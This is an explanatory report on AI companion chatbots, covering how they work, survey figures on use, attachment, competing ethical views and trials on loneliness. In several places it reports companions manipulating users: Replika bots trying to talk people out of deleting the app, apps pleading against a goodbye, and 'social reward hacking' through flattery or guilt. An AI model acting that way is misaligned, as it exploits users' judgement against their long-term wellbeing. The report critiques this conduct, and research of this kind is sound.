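# AI companions: attachment, manipulation and knowing whether one is talking to a human

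## What AI companions are, how they are built and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies design and sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in a similar way, telling them about their day or asking what to do about a quarrel. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term that includes personal advice, emotional support and role-play. This definition is broad, and pollsters who define companionship differently arrive at very different numbers of users.

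### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. Nomi also starts users with one companion, though subscribers can create more. On Character.AI and Talkie, users write and publish characters, such as a cartoon hero or a boyfriend, and other users choose which to talk to. The two designs have been merging. Rauh and colleagues planned to study apps with one companion per user but had to widen their scope because most apps marketed as companions offered many characters. On Linky, one of the five popular apps they examined, users receive unprompted messages from senders who may be other people or characters.

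General-purpose assistants have grown warmer in manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Scores rose by just under one point a year. Because a model did the scoring, the upward trend is more reliable than the exact rate. The trend suggests that companion apps and assistants now differ more in marketing and set-up than in what the underlying software can do.

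### How a companion works

Every AI companion runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation, one word or word fragment at a time. A company trains the model on a very large body of writing, then adjusts it to produce the kind of answer people rate highly, a step known as preference training. The company then freezes the model, so the billions of numbers that make it up stay the same whoever is talking to it. Thousands of companions with different names and faces can run on the same model.

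The app turns the model into a particular character by placing a block of written instructions, called the persona, before the user's first message. The persona includes a name, an age, a history and a way of talking. Nomi has users type much of this into free-text boxes. Paradot gives each character a job, a home city and a photo gallery. With a different persona, the same model plays a different character. Some people also customize general assistants, though less extensively. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, draws on a survey in which 19% of the adults who used AI for social or personal purposes had given their chatbot a name, and 28% had given it instructions on how to treat them.

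The model does not retain anything from a conversation after it produces a reply, so each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model the persona, the recent conversation and the new message. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long relationship the older conversation eventually drops out. To make up for this, the app saves facts about the user in a database, such as a sister called Ana or a job interview on Tuesday. When the user writes on Wednesday, the app searches the database, finds the interview and adds it before the user's message so that the companion can ask how it went.

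Only a file on a company's server lasts from one session to the next. It holds the persona, the notes and usually the transcripts. The model runs only when the app calls it, but some apps give the opposite impression. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's "diary" and memory features reinforce the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. If a note is wrong, the companion will repeat the error as fluently as it would repeat correct information.

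For many purposes, the file belongs to the company. Robb and Mann (2025) note in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that Character.AI's terms of June 2025 gave the firm a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use what people write there. Training a later model on such transcripts may shape its general behaviour, but does not give it a dependable record of any one person.

In the simplest voice setup, one program turns the user's speech into text, the language model replies in text, and another program reads the reply aloud. Newer models can handle sound directly. Many apps also add a moving avatar, generated pictures or video calls. A timer or rule in the app triggers notifications, such as a message sent to the user's phone in the character's name after some hours of silence. The apps earn money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they benefit financially when users return.

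A company can alter any of these layers overnight. In February 2023, days after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using people's data, Luka stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic talk. Users found that their companions behaved differently, even though the names and shared history were unchanged. Luka later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

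### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People confided in chatbots long before chatbots used language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, applied a rule attached to that word, swapped the pronouns and returned the result as a question. A user who typed "I am unhappy" might be asked how long they had been unhappy. If no keyword matched, ELIZA replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The therapist's role suited the program because a therapist can turn every statement back on the speaker without seeming ignorant.

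Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so she could continue in private. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its replies became known as the ELIZA effect. A 2026 model's replies follow what the user has said in a way that ELIZA's never did, and whether that amounts to understanding is disputed, so people who talk to one are not necessarily making the same mistake. But a person's feeling of being understood is poor evidence either way, since ELIZA could produce it with a few pages of rules.

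Replika brought AI companions to a mass audience. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, lost a friend in 2015 and turned his text messages into a chatbot. By her account, Replika, which Luka released in November 2017, grew out of that chatbot. It had two million users within months. In April 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, half a million people downloaded it. By 2025, more than 40 million people had signed up, though far fewer still talked to it. Character.AI, founded by two former Google engineers, opened to the public in September 2022, and ChatGPT followed two months later. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023 and began adding memory across conversations in 2024. These additions gave an assistant that people already used for work most of the features of a companion.

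### How many people use them

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to a count cited by Rauh and colleagues. But these apps account for a small part of the use of AI for companionship.

Before a trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 UK adults taking part. In the survey, 33% said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant. These last two figures are presumably percentages of the people who reported such use, since only 33% of the sample did, and that would mean fewer than 2% of UK adults had used a dedicated app in this way. The odds of using AI for these purposes fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they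 were about a third lower for someone twenty years older. The sample matched the census, but participants were also willing to spend a month chatting to an AI for research, which may push the figures up.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center had the polling firm YouGov survey 4,031 American adult internet users in May 2026 and classed 27% of them as "AI companion users". The group includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common was to amuse themselves, at 66% of the group. Just 20% of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all the adults surveyed. These smaller numbers are more appropriate if "companion" is taken to mean something like a friend. A more direct measure is that 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of internet-using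 adults.

The broadest evidence on young people is a Gallup survey covering 16 countries. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives the sample as 15,925 people aged 15 to 22, whom Gallup questioned between late May and late August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The match with the British figure of 33% is a coincidence. Gallup counted advice separately; under a definition that includes personal advice, like that of Rauh and colleagues, some of the 68% would count as companion users, and the total share could be far higher. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

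The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that Robb and Mann analysed for Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy organisation that wants nobody under 18 to use such products. The teenagers first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters", which gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. ChatGPT or Claude could also count if someone used them that way, but the definition excluded homework helpers. Even so, Robb told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that the result was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them.

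Other answers in the same survey support his doubt. About 52% of the teenagers said they used companions at least a few times a month, and 13% said they used them daily. But when asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "a tool or program", while 33% chose at least one social use, such as practising conversation, seeking emotional support or role-playing. Only 9% chose "friend or best friend", and 8% chose romantic or flirtatious interaction.

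Two later surveys from the same organisation differ in how clearly they separate companions from other AI. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), interviewers asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about specific activities. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children, and 5% of the AI users did so every day. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) treats chatbots and companions as a single category, so it counts a child who once asked ChatGPT about volcanoes together with one who talks to a Replika every night. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds have "interacted with" an AI companion, more than double the share of UK adults as a whole. The gap is probably due partly to age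 and partly to the phrase "interacted with", which covers even a single conversation.

In surveys of several populations, about a third of respondents said they had at some point used AI for company or to talk about their feelings. A smaller share, which seems to be between 4% and 10%, confide in it daily or consider it a friend. They are a minority of users, but they still number in the millions because these products are so widely used.

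### Attachment, and how to study it

Researchers borrow from attachment theory to describe what those people may feel. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later psychologists extended it to adult couples. An attached person seeks to be close to the other, turns to them for comfort when frightened or upset, and feels distress at separation. Attachment to a parent or a spouse is ordinary and mostly good for people, not a disorder. It differs from emotional dependence, in which someone needs the other in order to feel well, or keeps going back even when doing so gives less pleasure or does harm.

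Researchers can look for the same signs in chatbot users. Among the American companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 51% agreed that talking to AI helped them feel better when stressed or upset. Stronger signs were less common. 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, while 36% said they would not miss it at all. Only 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. Many psychologists would call the bond parasocial, whatever its strength, because one side is attached to someone or something that cannot return the feeling. The term was first applied to television audiences who felt they knew the presenter. One important difference is that a chatbot replies to its user, which the presenter never did.

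Surveys like these count people at a single moment, which limits what researchers can infer from them. If companion users turn out to be lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have gone to it because they were already lonely, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may have led to both. A longitudinal study measures the same people several times, so it can show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but it cannot rule out that the move caused both. A randomised trial can, within the limits of chance, because the researchers randomly assign people to chatbots, so people who have just moved should be about equally common in every group.

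A study can combine the two designs, as Kirk and colleagues did when they assigned participants at random and then followed them for four weeks. One weakness of trials is that participants talk to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to, often for a few minutes a day, whereas the users who most worry clinicians sought one out and may spend the whole evening with it.

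## Three views of machine companionship

People judge whether a finding about AI companions is good or bad news partly by what they think companionship is for. Some think a chatbot's company is a good that adults may choose for themselves. Others see it as a hazard that society should keep from children and limit for everyone else. Still others accept the companionship but object to chatbots that pass for people or that companies design to exploit their users. Few writers on the subject hold just one of these views.

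### A good that adults may choose

The case for AI companions begins with a shortage of human company. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) writes that rich people can pay for company, but there is not enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. Roughly half of Americans over sixty say they feel lonely, though the figure depends on how the question is worded, and some have outlived all their friends. Pets help some people, but others cannot look after one, and pets cannot hold a conversation. Bloom thinks that refusing even to explore chatbot companionship for people in that position can start to look cruel.

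Users often describe the benefit as feeling heard. One Reddit user whom Bloom quotes had been crying and opened ChatGPT "because I had no one to talk to about it", and found that it could explain a feeling the user could not. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, instructed a chatbot to be friendly and caring, talked to it for 15 minutes a day and felt better, which led him to run experiments on loneliness. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, spent weeks messaging a chatbot she had made from her dead friend's texts. In Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, she calls this strange at times but "very healing".

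A chatbot is also available at any hour. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who fell in love with an AI character and noted that it "will never get tired" and never takes longer to reply. The blogger enjoyed talking to it more than to 99% of people. But the same post describes hours of chatting without a break and a growing sense of addiction.

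Molly Crockett, a cognitive scientist, objects to the experiments in which chatbots outdo people at empathy. She argues that the experiments make the people in them perform emotionless tasks, like bots, and that a patient with a frightening diagnosis wants "socially embedded care that truly nourishes us". Bloom agrees that people often need a person, but replies that not everyone has one. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026) that society helped create this shortage by cutting the funding for therapy and social work, that screens have made people lonelier, and that the technology industry now offers chatbots as the cure. This is a good argument against a health service buying chatbots in place of nurses. It is a weaker argument against a widower using one, because his going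 without would not restore the funding.

When critics point to users who have come to harm, Bloom asks what the alternative was. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which sometimes kill people but should be judged by whether they do so less often than human drivers. Likewise, he wants to know whether people become depressed, delusional or suicidal more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend. He is right about the comparison. It is harder to make than with cars, though, because a crash happens at a particular time and place, while despair can build for months in someone who confides in several people and a chatbot.

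The result of the comparison also depends on the person. Bloom's example is an 80-year-old woman with dementia who repeats herself and has no visitors. A chatbot would talk to her for hours. Her alternative is silence, whereas a 15-year-old might otherwise spend the evening with friends. In the British survey by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, younger adults were more likely to use AI for company.

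The dementia case is also hard to defend as a matter of choice, because a person with dementia may not remember that she is talking to a machine. It supports AI companions as a kindness or a treatment. A healthy adult's claim to one rests on liberty, and a defender can compare using one to reading fiction. A reader who cries over a novel knows the heroine never lived. Her tears are real, nobody has fooled her, and nobody thinks she needs permission. A man who says good night to his Replika may be doing much the same with a character that answers.

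Fiction is a poor comparison for a companion that does more than answer. A novel ends and is the same for every reader, whereas a companion adapts to one person and may send them a notification when they stop writing. Pets show that company need not be human to be worth having. But a dog has feelings about its owner, and walking it gets the owner out of the house.

Kuyda responds to worries about the business by saying that Replika makes its money from subscriptions. She told Fortune (2023) that it therefore did not try to maximise engagement, and that it nudged users to go out and meet real people. Subscriptions do remove the advertising incentive to hold users' attention, but the company still loses revenue if a user who no longer needs the app cancels.

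### A hazard to keep from children and limit for others

Turkle came to her view by studying Tamagotchis, egg-shaped digital pets that owners had to feed and look after, and later Paro, a robot seal designed as a companion for the elderly. In her *Preface to the 10th Anniversary edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, Turkle writes that people believed even these simple machines cared for them, and began to care in return. Warnings did little to weaken the appeal. In June 2024 she showed her Harvard classmates ChatGPT's speaking voice and spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. Over the next few days, the classmates asked her to help them install it.

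Turkle's main argument is that people need the friction that chatbots spare them. By friction she means that another person disagrees, has bad days and wants something back. She thinks people learn to understand others by putting up with it. In a CNN interview that MIT News quotes, she added that "there is no intimacy without vulnerability", and that AI offers connection without vulnerability.

Bloom accepts much of this. He imagines a teenager who never learns to notice that he is boring people, because his AI companion responds to every monologue as if it were captivating, and an adult who gets worse at apologising. He also takes from the neuroscientist John Cacioppo the idea that loneliness is a signal, like hunger, which drives people to look for company. A chatbot that relieves the loneliness leaves the person isolated. Bloom would give companions to people who cannot act on the signal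 and only suffer from it, especially the very old and the cognitively impaired. He worries about what many others, above all the young, will lose.

Turkle also argues that a machine has no life in which the user plays a part, and that when the user turns away it does not care "if you cook dinner or commit suicide". She defines empathy as including a commitment to stay the course, so a chatbot can only perform it. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) describe the same imbalance, in which the user confides in a system that responds without "reciprocity, vulnerability, or accountability". They recommend that people treat conversational AI as a tool.

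One might answer that a diary has no stake in its owner's life either, and nobody warns against diaries. Unlike a diary, though, a chatbot calls itself "I". Turkle told Laine Perfas that using the first person is "the original sin of chatbots", because people are biologically inclined to respond to a speaker who is not there. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the complaint from the chatbot's lack of a stake to its pretence of being someone. If the pretence does the damage, a chatbot that dropped it might be no worse than a diary.

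The argument from friction is strongest for children, who may never acquire a skill that an adult who leans on a chatbot may lose. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, retells a case from Turkle's new book of the same name. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago calls his grandparents in China on the same phone he uses for ChatGPT, and he puts the chatbot in the same category as them. Turkle predicts that children with an ideal listener in their pocket "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". Cooperman adds that teachers already describe pupils who seem unable to put themselves in another child's place. We cannot tell from such impressions whether chatbots are the cause.

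Like Common Sense Media, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Noorily want age limits. In *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), they call for strong age protections because children are particularly vulnerable to emotional manipulation. But they also list practising conversation as a good use for people with social anxiety or autism, and a ban below 18 would take that practice away from teenagers in this group. Supporters of a ban could reply, with Bloom's teenager in mind, that a chatbot is a poor practice partner because it never gets bored.

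Adults who are already lonely may also be at particular risk. Kirk and colleagues say that loneliness or poor relationships often come before a strong attachment to an AI, and they describe a possible cycle. An undemanding companion could leave a lonely person less able to cope with compromise and conflict, which would make human company harder to keep and the chatbot more necessary. If this cycle is real, the chatbot replaces the search for friends, even if defenders of companions are right that it cannot replace friends the user does not have.

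The same testimony can support either side. Frances and Noorily report that when Character.AI began to restrict users under 18, young people filled forums with grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens". One reader will take this as evidence of how much the chatbots mattered to these teenagers, and another as a sign that the teenagers should never have come to rely on them.

Turkle's remedies for adults are milder than her diagnosis. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports that she advises a hard line against AI that promises to be a good friend. But in an NPR interview summarised by MIT News, she grants that relationships with chatbots can be beneficial. Her preface recommends habits and institutions rather than prohibitions, such as keeping phones out of the bedroom and reviving the social life of parks and libraries. Her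 position on what adults may do is therefore closer to Bloom's than her language suggests. He points out that nobody has to take an AI friend, and that users who want less flattery can ask for it in the settings. Unfortunately, the people who most need contradicting are probably the least likely to change that setting.

### A wrong of deception and design

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI that passes for a person to forged money. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called such systems "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them on. A forged banknote harms people besides the one who accepts it, because once forgeries circulate everybody has to check every note. Dennett expected counterfeit people to do similar harm, and he thought the damage to trust would be enormous even if the public learned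 reliable ways to expose them.

Dennett also argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that rich or powerful owners of convincing fake people could exploit the public's fears until people accepted their own subjugation. He warned that, unlike nuclear bombs, these systems can reproduce, so people might permanently lose control of them. His remedy was again modelled on the treatment of money. Many banknotes carry a pattern, the EURion constellation, that photocopiers recognise. Dennett wanted computer scientists to give AI fakes a comparable mark, phone and computer manufacturers to install software that detects it, and the law to set "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it.

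It is less clear how much of Dennett's argument applies to companions. It counts against a chatbot that poses as a single woman on a dating site, and it may also count against an app like Linky, where an unprompted message can come from a person or from a character. It does not count against a companion whose users know it is software, as people who download Replika do. As Daily Nous remarks, Dennett had little to say about personal life.

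Dennett had long held that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict what it will do, a policy he called the intentional stance. Some readers of Daily Nous asked how he could then call an AI companion a fake friend if a lonely man finds it useful to treat it as a friend. Other readers answered that a system can have beliefs in this sense without being a person, so one can grant that a chatbot believes it is Tuesday and still forbid it to pose as a human. That answer seems right, and it means that a ban on posing as a human does not have to wait for a theory of consciousness.

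In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, fears that people who know they are talking to an AI will still come to believe it is conscious. He calls this danger "seemingly conscious AI". Such a system would combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long and accurate memory, claims of experience, a sense of self, apparent desires, and the freedom to set goals and act on them. In August 2025 he thought developers could build one within two or three years, but only if they chose to. He expects that some users would then fall in love with it or campaign for its rights. It would be hard to prove to them that it wasn't conscious, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness. He considers the debate about whether AI really is conscious a distraction in the near term, since people will act on the illusion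 either way.

Suleyman wants companions to enter people's lives "in a healthy way", and his formula is "personality without personhood". In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks for AI that does not claim to feel emotions such as shame, guilt or jealousy. He also wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement. Under such rules, Replika could still remember a user's sister, but it would have to give up the diary that makes the character seem active while the app is closed. Users might lose some of the comfort. De Freitas felt better because the chatbot seemed to understand him, and we cannot tell by argument alone whether that feeling would survive regular interruptions.

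A deeper objection is that if an AI really were conscious, a rule against mentioning its feelings would conceal a wrong. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, replies that there is no evidence of consciousness in any AI today, and that it very likely depends on biology. He accuses Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, of circular reasoning. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and people then take Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a hint that it may be conscious. The criticism is sound, but it also applies to denials, since a model trained to deny having feelings would deny them whether or not it had any. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. By his own reasoning, that evidence would have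 to come from something other than models' statements about themselves.

Kirk and colleagues focus more on what a chatbot does to its user over time than on what it is. "Alignment" means getting AI to do what people want. Usually, the system is thought to learn a person's goals, and the person's feedback shows how well it is doing. This assumes that the goals don't change. In a long relationship they may, because a companion that someone talks to every night can change both what they want and how they judge the companion. In machine learning terms, the AI influences both the reward function (the goals) and the reward signal (the feedback). Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

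Kirk and colleagues call one way of failing "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its makers did not intend, like an imagined cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a companion uses warmth, flattery or guilt to raise a short-term score, such as the length of a conversation or the user's rating, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people find it harder to guard against a side effect than against deliberate deception.

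Unlike Turkle, they consider it largely irrelevant whether the AI feels anything, because what affects a person is the perception of being in a relationship. They judge a companion by whether it supports three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of being connected to others). A chatbot that reliably supported these needs would be acceptable even if it felt nothing.

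Someone then has to decide what is good for a user in the long term. A company that decides this acts as the user's guardian while having a commercial interest in him, but if the user decides, the companion may already have shaped his answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest tools that show people how a relationship is affecting them, so they can notice patterns they would not endorse on reflection. They concede that it is hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. This is a large concession, because their whole proposal depends on that distinction.

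One of the founders supports the proposal. In *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda calls for AI whose success depends on human happiness and flourishing, not on clicks and screen time. But Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive on the appeal of something that is always there and never criticises: "how can you not fall in love with that?" They take the remark as a sign that some developers may not prioritise this risk.

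### What counts as manipulation

Hardly anyone defends manipulation, so how the word is defined matters. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often with a hidden aim. It works through something like guilt, flattery or a false belief, whereas honest persuasion offers reasons the person can weigh. Manipulation tends to stop working once the person sees how it is done.

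A friend who says "stay a little longer" to a guest putting on her coat is appealing to her feelings, but he is also telling her something true and relevant, that he enjoys her company. She can weigh that against her early start tomorrow and go home, so he is not manipulating her. If he knows that she feels guilty about her mother, who died alone, and adds that nobody should have to spend the night alone, he is using her guilt to bypass her judgement. That is manipulation even though his aim is obvious. He would also be manipulating her if he sounded as warm as he did at first but wanted her to oversleep and miss an interview for a job he is after himself. The same words would then give her a false idea of why he is speaking, and she would leave at once if she knew the real reason.

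When a companion produces the same sentence, whether it is manipulative also depends on more than the words. The persona may claim that it will miss the user. As far as anyone has shown, nothing in the software will miss her, and the model stops running for her once she closes the app. If the company keeps the line because it lengthens sessions, the line is manipulative, because she is told that the persona will miss her when the actual reason for the line is to keep her in the app. A user who has asked for a clingy character in a story is more like the reader of a novel, as long as she keeps in mind that it is a story.

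The line can arise without anyone at the company writing it, because preference training, or a test of which messages keep people talking, can favour it. Kirk and colleagues describe this kind of unintended influence, and it is why the definition does not require intent. A firm that keeps a message because it works, without asking why, is still exploiting its users' judgement. The example is realistic, since Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app, and some companion apps answer a goodbye with a plea to stay. People who think adults should be free to choose their companions have as much reason as anyone to object, because a choice that a firm has engineered in this way is hardly the adult's own.

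### Where the views part on the facts

Some of the disagreement would survive any amount of research. Imagine a widow who is happy with her companion and sees her friends as often as before. Turkle could still say that nobody at the other end cares about her. Bloom agrees that dealing with a real person has a value of its own, and could still say that she is better off than she was. But much of the dispute turns on questions that evidence can answer:

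- After some months, are regular users less lonely than they would have been without a chatbot? The answer may differ between people with few human ties and people with many.
- Does time with a companion replace time with other people, and do young users get worse at handling disagreement and boredom?
- How often does attachment turn into dependence, and can anyone tell in advance whose will?
- Do people come to serious harm more often after confiding in a chatbot than after confiding in a person? The deaths behind the current lawsuits cannot supply a rate.
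- Do companies earn more by exploiting attachment, or do users abandon the products that do it? Kuyda's defence of subscriptions depends on the answer.
- Does a companion that someone trusts change their opinions and purchases more than a stranger or an advertisement would?
- Can people tell a machine from a human online, and does telling them weaken its hold? Dennett's marks and Suleyman's interruptions would achieve little if most people are like Turkle's classmates, who listened to the warning and then asked for the app.

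## Whether regular use leaves people less lonely or more

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how often they feel left out or lack companionship, and the answers depend partly on when they ask. Someone may feel less lonely for an hour after a pleasant conversation but no different the next morning. A chatbot can provide that short-term relief, but it is much less certain that months of such conversations leave people less lonely overall. Most of the longer studies point to no change or to slightly more loneliness.

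### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companions reduce loneliness comes from experiments in which people talked to a chatbot and then said how they felt. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among both those who talked to the chatbot and those who talked to a person. It fell by 3 points among those who watched YouTube, which could be due to chance, and rose by 5 among those who did nothing.

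This does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend, because the other person was a stranger whom the software had found within the past minute. The analysis included only 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a person, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points between the two groups. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for getting a confusing question wrong, although the results held when they included them.

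In another of their experiments, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged about 37 points before a conversation and 31 after it, and it fell during the conversations on all seven days. But most of the relief must have worn off by the next conversation, because loneliness before each conversation fell far more slowly over the week. That weekly decline was at least as fast in the group without a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. The version later published in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Its other experiments suggest that the relief comes mainly from feeling heard, and that neither distraction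 nor talking about oneself fully explains it.

People who had chosen to use a companion also gave favourable reports. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely and 43% severely or very severely so, though most felt they had people to support them. Half described Replika as a friend or companion, and nearly a quarter reported positive changes in how they acted or thought. Thirty volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

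Maples and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how a companion affects the rest of a person's social life. The social displacement hypothesis is that people put time and feeling into a chatbot that would otherwise go to other people, and so end up lonelier. The stimulation hypothesis is that the chatbot gives people confidence or practice that they carry into their human relationships. Of the students they surveyed, about 23% described stimulation, 8% described displacement, and the rest reported neither.

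These reports are a poor guide to what Replika does for the average person who tries it. The survey left out everyone who had quit the app within a month, and the students may not have noticed if their friendships were fading. Because they answered only once, nobody can tell whether they had become less lonely since they started using Replika. In late 2021, when they answered, Replika combined a language model with a large library of phrases built on scripts by clinical psychologists, so some of the benefit may have come from a feature that other companions lack.

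### Trials lasting several weeks

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, they texted a first-year student they did not know, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. At the end, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal. The trial changed the mind of Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the university, who had expected a supportive chatbot to be about as helpful as a fellow student.

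Talking to Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person, and Li thinks the chatbot may have fallen short because its users "never have the chance to give something back". That explanation is plausible but untested. A student who texts a classmate also gains an acquaintance she may meet in a lecture, which could reduce her loneliness even if she gave nothing back.

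Li's result can be reconciled with that of De Freitas and colleagues, who found that the chatbot eased loneliness as well as a person did, because the two studies measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt as soon as the conversation ended, while Li asked the day after the two weeks ended. A chatbot may ease loneliness as well as a stranger does for a quarter of an hour but have no lasting effect.

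Guingrich and Graziano (2025) also found no overall effect in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, in which 183 people either talked to Replika, a commercial companion, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Neither loneliness nor the participants' relationships with other people differed significantly between the groups. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of about ninety people would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average) four times in five, but a difference of 0.1 only about one time in ten.

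The null result may also hide differences between users. People who most wanted company at the start were more likely to see Replika as having humanlike qualities such as consciousness, and those who did reported that it affected their dealings with family and friends more. Guingrich and Graziano think this could be how chatbots affect human relationships. However, their measure of impact counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it does not show whether these people gained or lost.

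*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation made a significant difference to loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which varied how relationship-seeking the AI was, also found no effect on psychological health after a month. Because everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a chatbot, it cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

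Fang and colleagues found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because something else could have caused both. For example, a breakup in the second week could leave a woman lonelier at the end of the month and also lead her to spend more evenings with the chatbot.

Random assignment does not prevent this mistake, because the researchers randomly assigned only the version of the chatbot and the kind of conversation. People chose for themselves how much to talk. Adjusting for how lonely the woman was on the first day would not help either, since the breakup came later. Heavy use may still have made her loneliness worse. To find out, the researchers would have had to randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, too.

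### Studies lasting a year

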